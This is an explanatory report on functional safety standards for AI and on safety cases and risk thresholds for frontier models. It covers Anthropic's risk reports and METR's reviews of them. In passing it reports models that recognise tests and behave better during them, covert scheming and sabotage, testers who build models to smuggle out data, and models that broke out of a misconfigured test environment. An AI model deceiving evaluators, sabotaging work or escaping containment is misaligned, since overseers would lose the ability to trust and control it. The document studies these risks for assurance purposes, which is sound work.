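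The backup and supervisor designs have a clear advantage here because most of the safety case can rely on conventional components. Voting designs still require evidence about how the learned models fail.

### An AI adviser for hydrogen ships

In *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces*, Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin (2026) use TR 5469 to design a system for refuelling ships with compressed hydrogen, which can burn at concentrations of 4% or more in air. A conventional system shuts down refuelling automatically when the concentration reaches 4%. The AI forecasts how a leak will spread, so that operators can increase ventilation or slow the refuelling before a shutdown is needed. It can recommend actions but not carry them out. The paper classifies it as level D.

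The forecast has two stages. Seven small neural networks estimate the leak rate from sensor readings in the first ten seconds, and the system averages their estimates. A statistical model called a Gaussian process then predicts the concentration at each point, with a range of uncertainty. The researchers had no data from a ship, so they used 22 physical experiments and 10 simulations of leaks in a channel 5.8 metres long.

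On test data, the average error in the leak rate was 0.052 grams per second, for leaks of about 0.04 to 1.27 grams per second. The average error in concentration was about 1.8 percentage points when the researchers supplied the true leak rate, which operators would not know, and 2.5 points with the estimated rate. An error of 2.5 points is large compared with a shutdown limit of 4%, but the error may be smaller near the limit, since the test readings averaged about 10%. The 95% uncertainty ranges were cautious and contained 99% of the readings, but they averaged about 13 points wide, so an operator would often be unable to tell whether the concentration would soon cross the limit.

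The networks also severely underestimated leaks above 1 gram per second, for which they had few examples. The forecast is therefore likely to be too reassuring when the leak is worst. The design includes a component that would warn operators about unfamiliar data, but the researchers have not built it yet. Flehmig and colleagues accept that such models cannot reach the low failure rates that safety functions usually need, but they argue that the AI adds no risk because the independent shutdown still works.

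The level D classification is debatable. The forecasts are meant to make shutdowns less frequent, and TR 5469's example of level C is a technique that changes how often a safety system has to act. If operators came to rely on the forecasts and stopped responding to early sensor readings, shutdowns could become more frequent. In the reactor example, twice as many demands would mean twice as many explosions, even if the safety function worked as before. At level C, the designers would need additional evidence about the model unless it was class I. Keeping the shutdown independent is still the right choice, but the advice may still affect safety.

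### The third edition

The IEC has been revising IEC 61508. Voting on the final text of the third edition closed on 13 November 2026, and the IEC catalogue still listed it as in development after that date. If the vote succeeded, publication would normally follow six weeks later, around the end of the year. *Standards Development*, from the 61508 Association, a British industry group, gives early 2027 as the expected date.

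The 2025 draft of part 1 brought AI into the standard's scope by technology class. According to *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems*, a notice from the British standards body BSI, the draft applied to class I software, and to class II only in combination with ISO/IEC TS 22440, a new Technical Specification on AI and functional safety. It did not apply to class III software, although a firm could still use SILs for the hardware that runs it. The IEC's summary of the final text also lists a clarification of AI by technology class among the main changes.

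TS 22440 is meant to turn the ideas in TR 5469 into requirements. BSI describes it as covering all types of AI, with specific detail on machine learning. Voting on the committee draft of part 3, which contains examples, closed on 11 April 2026, according to ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*. In October, Flehmig and colleagues still described the specification as under development. If the third edition is published before TS 22440 and keeps the draft's rule, a manufacturer with a class II component won't be able to fully apply the standard until TS 22440 is available.

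Some changes to part 3, on software, are also relevant to AI. The IEC lists new requirements for regression testing, which means repeating earlier tests after a change to check that nothing else has broken. Any firm that retrains a model faces the same task. The IEC also lists new requirements for the tools engineers use to develop software, which could matter when an AI system writes the code for a safety function.

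### Standards for particular industries

Several industries have adapted IEC 61508 or developed standards alongside it. Carmakers use ISO 26262 for failures in electronic systems and ISO 21448 for hazards that arise when nothing has broken, as when a working camera system fails to recognise a pedestrian in low sunlight. Many failures of learned models are of this second kind. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), or ISO/PAS 8800, covers AI in vehicles, and ISO's *New work items* (2026) includes a proposal for a part on definitions and concepts. Medical software follows IEC 62304, which grades software by the harm a failure could cause and sets no target failure rate. Machinery has IEC 62061, whose definitions the IEC aligned with IEC 61508 in 2021, and nuclear plants have IEC 61513, now in its third edition (IEC, 2026). IEC 61508 requires engineers to consider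 deliberate attacks when they analyse hazards, but refers them to other standards for the defences, including the IEC 62443 series on industrial security. With a learned model, those defences have to protect the training data as well as the plant's network, because an attacker who can alter the data can change how the model behaves.

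## Safety cases and risk limits for the most capable AI models

ISO/IEC Guide 51, written for committees that deal with safety, defines safety as freedom from risk that is not tolerable. Risk combines the likelihood of a harm with its severity. Tolerable risk is the level people accept in a given context, based on society's current values. No product is completely safe under this definition, so the Guide advises committees to use the word "safe" sparingly.

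Under the Guide, designers also follow a set order of work. They start from the intended use and reasonably foreseeable misuse, identify the hazards, estimate each risk and reduce it until the remaining risk is tolerable. To reduce a risk, they change the design first, then add protective devices, and use warnings only for the risk that is left. IEC 61508 sets numerical targets for electronic protection. The Guide's definition of safety applies reasonably well to frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, because one can ask whether a model's risk is tolerable, but the method is much harder to apply.

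### What a general-purpose model lacks

Engineers can draw a boundary around a chemical reactor and define everything inside it as the equipment under control. That boundary is harder to draw for a general-purpose model, which may draft letters, operate a laptop and run inside another company's agent. Carmakers limit a similar problem by defining an operational design domain, which is the set of conditions a vehicle is built for, and a safe fallback for when the vehicle leaves it. *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to agents in power grids and communication networks. The approach should work for an agent with one job, but the developer of a general-purpose model does not know most of the tasks its customers will give it.

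The list of possible AI hazards is open-ended. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 170 tested only for risks that were already defined, while two looked for entirely unforeseen behaviour.

A demand rate is easier to estimate for everyday harms. Yu and colleagues multiply the share of harmful requests that a model fails to refuse by how common such requests are in real conversations. Claude 3 Haiku, a small model from 2024, refused 97.8% of test requests about self-harm and 95.1% of those involving hate or toxicity. Self-harm requests made up 0.05% of conversations and hateful ones 0.14%, so the estimated failure rates are about 1 in 91,000 queries and 1 in 15,000, respectively. At ten million queries a day, these similar refusal rates would lead to about 110 failures on self-harm and 690 on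 hate or toxicity. Nobody has a comparable figure for attempts to make a pathogen with a model's help, and someone making a serious attempt will keep rephrasing the request until it works.

The reactor also had an obvious safe state, reached by cutting off the feed. Switching off a model prevents new actions but does not undo earlier ones, such as sending an email or deleting a database. Once a developer has published a model's weights, nobody can switch off every copy. Refusing to answer is not always safe either, for example when someone asks what to do about an overdose.

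Britain's safety regulator has long treated a 1 in 10,000 chance of death per year as the highest tolerable risk that a hazardous plant may impose on a member of the public, and about 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. No public authority has set an equivalent figure for a catastrophe caused by AI. Developers set their own thresholds and can revise them. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists updated thresholds for automated AI research and for biological and chemical weapons. Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company, objects that the third version of its safety policy dropped unilateral commitments to slow down or stop when the company cannot show that risks are under control. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defends the change as necessary flexibility.

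### How a safety case works

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Suppose a company wants an AI agent to repair software that handles customer records:

- **Claim.** The agent cannot send customer records outside the company while it does this work.
- **Argument.** The agent runs on an isolated machine. The only way out is a gateway, which blocks all but two addresses.
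- **Evidence.** An engineer has checked the gateway's settings, and a team of testers failed to get data out in 500 attempts.
- **Objection.** One of the two permitted addresses is a public code library, and the agent could upload records there.

The company now has to either make the library read-only or state openly that it accepts the remaining risk. Safety engineers call such an objection a defeater. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues, 2025) bases its method on looking for defeaters, because people who write safety cases tend to collect evidence that supports their case. A similar failure occurred during cybersecurity tests in 2026, when Claude models broke into real companies' systems because a misconfiguration had connected a supposedly closed test environment to the internet.

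Some standards make safety cases compulsory. IEC 62425, on railway signalling, requires a supplier to define the system, report on how it managed quality and safety, explain why the design is technically safe, and refer to the safety cases of any subsystems. ISO/IEC/IEEE 15026-2 covers assurance cases in general and requires them to contain claims, arguments, evidence and assumptions. It does not govern the quality of those parts, so a case with a weak argument can still conform.

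IEC 61508 does not explicitly require a safety case. It relies on an assessor who must be more independent of the project as the potential harm increases, and who must come from a separate organisation for the highest safety integrity level. Much of the assessment involves checking the work against the standard's clauses. A safety case is more useful where suitable clauses do not exist, because the developer has to explain why the system is safe. Chen and colleagues make this point about cars in which a single learned system turns camera images into steering commands, and it applies even more strongly to frontier models.

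### Borrowing the tools

*Risk assessment at AGI companies* (Leonie Koessler and Jonas Schuett, 2023) reviews ten techniques that AI developers could take from other industries. Many of these also appear in IEC 31010, a catalogue of risk assessment techniques that the IEC's dependability committee maintains with ISO. The same committee writes standards on fault trees, which trace a failure back to combinations of smaller failures, and on failure modes and effects analysis, which examines what happens when each part of a system fails.

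These two methods require a system with identifiable parts. A neural network does not have such parts, although the servers, filters and access controls around it do. Other techniques in the review require less. In a bow tie analysis, a team draws one dangerous event, such as the theft of a model's weights, in the middle of a page, with causes on the left, consequences on the right and barriers on the lines between them. In the Delphi technique, experts give estimates anonymously, read each other's reasons and revise their estimates. The bow tie shows which paths have no barrier, and the Delphi technique shows how much experts disagree, but neither measures a failure rate.

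In *Safety Cases* (2024), Joshua Clymer and colleagues sorted the possible arguments that an advanced AI system is safe into four kinds. A developer can argue that the system is unable to cause a catastrophe, that control measures would stop it from doing so, that it is trustworthy despite being able to do harm, or that credible AI advisers judge it safe. In *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), Marie Buhl and colleagues explained how companies and regulators could use safety cases.

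Work since then has moved from proposals to trials. In early 2025, researchers from the UK government's AI Security Institute and Redwood Research, a safety lab, sketched a control argument for an agent working inside an AI company. The argument relies on testers who build models that deliberately try to smuggle out data. The same year, Google DeepMind published 16 tests to support an inability argument about scheming, which means covertly working against the developer. In October, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) argued in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* that the company's deployed models posed a very low but not negligible risk of acting on their own in ways that contribute to a catastrophe.

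Anthropic released that report with a review by METR, a nonprofit that studies whether developers are on track to lose control of AI agents. *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) drew on unredacted drafts. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) extended the exercise to agents used inside Google, Meta and OpenAI as well as Anthropic.

### A test of the method

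Anthropic's August 2026 report covers models up to 15 July, mainly Claude Mythos 5 and one it calls Model 2. It rates the risk of catastrophe from misalignment (models pursuing aims their developers did not intend) as low, up from very low in the February report.

Anthropic's argument rests on eight claims. It holds that its models probably lack strong abilities to act covertly, and that severe, pervasive misalignment it has failed to notice is very unlikely. The misalignment it knows about, and any that appears only in special circumstances, should do little harm. If something did go wrong, safeguards such as monitoring would probably prevent a catastrophe, although Anthropic calls this only "somewhat likely" for a model with hidden, pervasive misalignment. Anthropic also claims that it has considered the right threats and that the risk of someone deliberately engineering a misaligned model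 is low.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's assessment in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published in October. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave much less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Based on examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

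In Clymer's terms, the reviewers accepted the inability argument and found the arguments from control and trustworthiness too weak to rely on. An inability argument weakens as models become more capable, and this one already had little margin. In June, METR (2026) ran Mythos 5 on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks, but they were not hard enough to establish an upper limit on the model's abilities. METR still judged that Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, partly because the results fitted the earlier trend.

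An explicit limit was next tested in November, when METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but considered it plausible that the July models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research. Unlike with a pressure limit, which either trips or does not, the developer and an informed outsider could examine the same models and disagree about whether the warning should have been triggered.

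Limited access to evidence was also a problem. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could veto or redact their review, though it did neither. METR saw far more for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. Readers can see METR's conclusion but cannot check much of the reasoning. The public rarely sees the evidence behind an industrial safety certificate either, but an accreditation body checks the assessor, which nobody does for frontier AI.

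*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would have to withdraw from an audit, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it. The article responds to Anthropic's promise, earlier in September 2026, to give embedded evaluators employee-like access. Such access would help evaluators gather evidence but would not change their authority. METR's published reviews do show that it is willing to criticise Anthropic.

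### Do these tools help or mislead?

Supporters of safety cases mostly accept that nobody can calculate a failure rate for a frontier model. They want developers to state their risk limits before testing and let outsiders judge the results. Outside review has already changed some documents. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, and Anthropic was revising the text by the time the review appeared. Yu and colleagues would go further and combine likelihood with severity, as engineers do. Only 36 of the 210 benchmarks they studied distinguish levels of harm, and 14 of those give a principled reason for the levels.

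Critics can point to the British Nimrod aircraft that caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006 and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. The official review by Charles Haddon-Cave found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the danger, partly because the people preparing it assumed that an aircraft with a long flying record was safe. The Nimrod's hazards were physical and discoverable, but an AI safety case may miss a hazard nobody has thought of, and a precise risk target would only disguise the gap. Showing from experience alone that the annual chance of a catastrophe is below 1 in a million would take about three million years without one, by the arithmetic used for the reactor.

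Unlike valves, models can sometimes recognise a test and behave better during it. This was METR's (2026) main disagreement with an earlier Anthropic report on Claude Opus 4.6, and Anthropic lists it among the limitations of its August report. More tests of the same kind cannot settle whether a model is doing this. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026), published on 3 December, describes combining fixed tests, monitoring during training and real use, and audits that try to provoke bad behaviour. Monitoring real use helps because the model is not being tested, but it finds problems only after they have started.

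Supporters reply that a written argument at least gives outsiders something to challenge. Because Anthropic's report separated its grounds, METR could say which ones it accepted. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* also credits the company with disclosing much that it did not have to, including a case of unmonitored agents with access to sensitive resources. Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases but make them shorter and call them "risk cases". The critics' best answer is that hurried readers will remember the word "low" but not the objections.

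Both sides have a point, but the modest version of the supporters' argument is stronger. Independent assessment exposed real weaknesses in 2026 without using a failure rate. Numerical targets are much less useful until someone can measure the quantities they refer to, and a rating of "low" is best read as expert judgement about particular models at a particular date.

### Catastrophic risk in formal standards

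In *Standards for AI Governance*, a 2019 report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, Peter Cihon found that ISO and the IEC were concentrating on market efficiency and the IEEE on ethics, while leading AI laboratories that worried about longer-term safety were largely absent from both efforts. Cihon urged these laboratories to build the capacity to take part, to develop their own standards in parallel, and to use standards to spread a culture of responsible research.

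Work outside the formal standards bodies has gone furthest. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI set up the Frontier Model Forum in 2023 to develop shared safety practices, and the thresholds and risk reports that developers publish now serve as informal standards. Some safety researchers have worked through the slower formal process. People from SaferAI, a French nonprofit, have worked on risk management in the European committee JTC 21 and in SC 42. Rokas Gipiškis and colleagues at the AI Standards Lab published a catalogue of risks and countermeasures for general-purpose models in 2024 and placed it in the public domain so that standards writers could copy from it.

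Their effect on the formal texts is hard to trace because JTC 21's drafts are confidential. The committee's remit also limits what they could achieve, because the European Commission asked it for standards on high-risk uses such as hiring, not on the most capable models. ISO/IEC 42001 lets firms set their own risk criteria, and the draft third edition of IEC 61508 excludes class III software, so a developer could hold every relevant certificate without showing that a catastrophe is unlikely.

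Safety researchers had more influence on the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI scientist who has warned about catastrophic risk, chaired one of the groups that drafted it. Its safety chapter names four risks that developers of the most capable models must assess: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Developers who sign the chapter must define in advance how much risk they will accept, then explain to the EU's AI Office why a model stays within that limit. This is close to a safety case, although the developer still proposes the limit.
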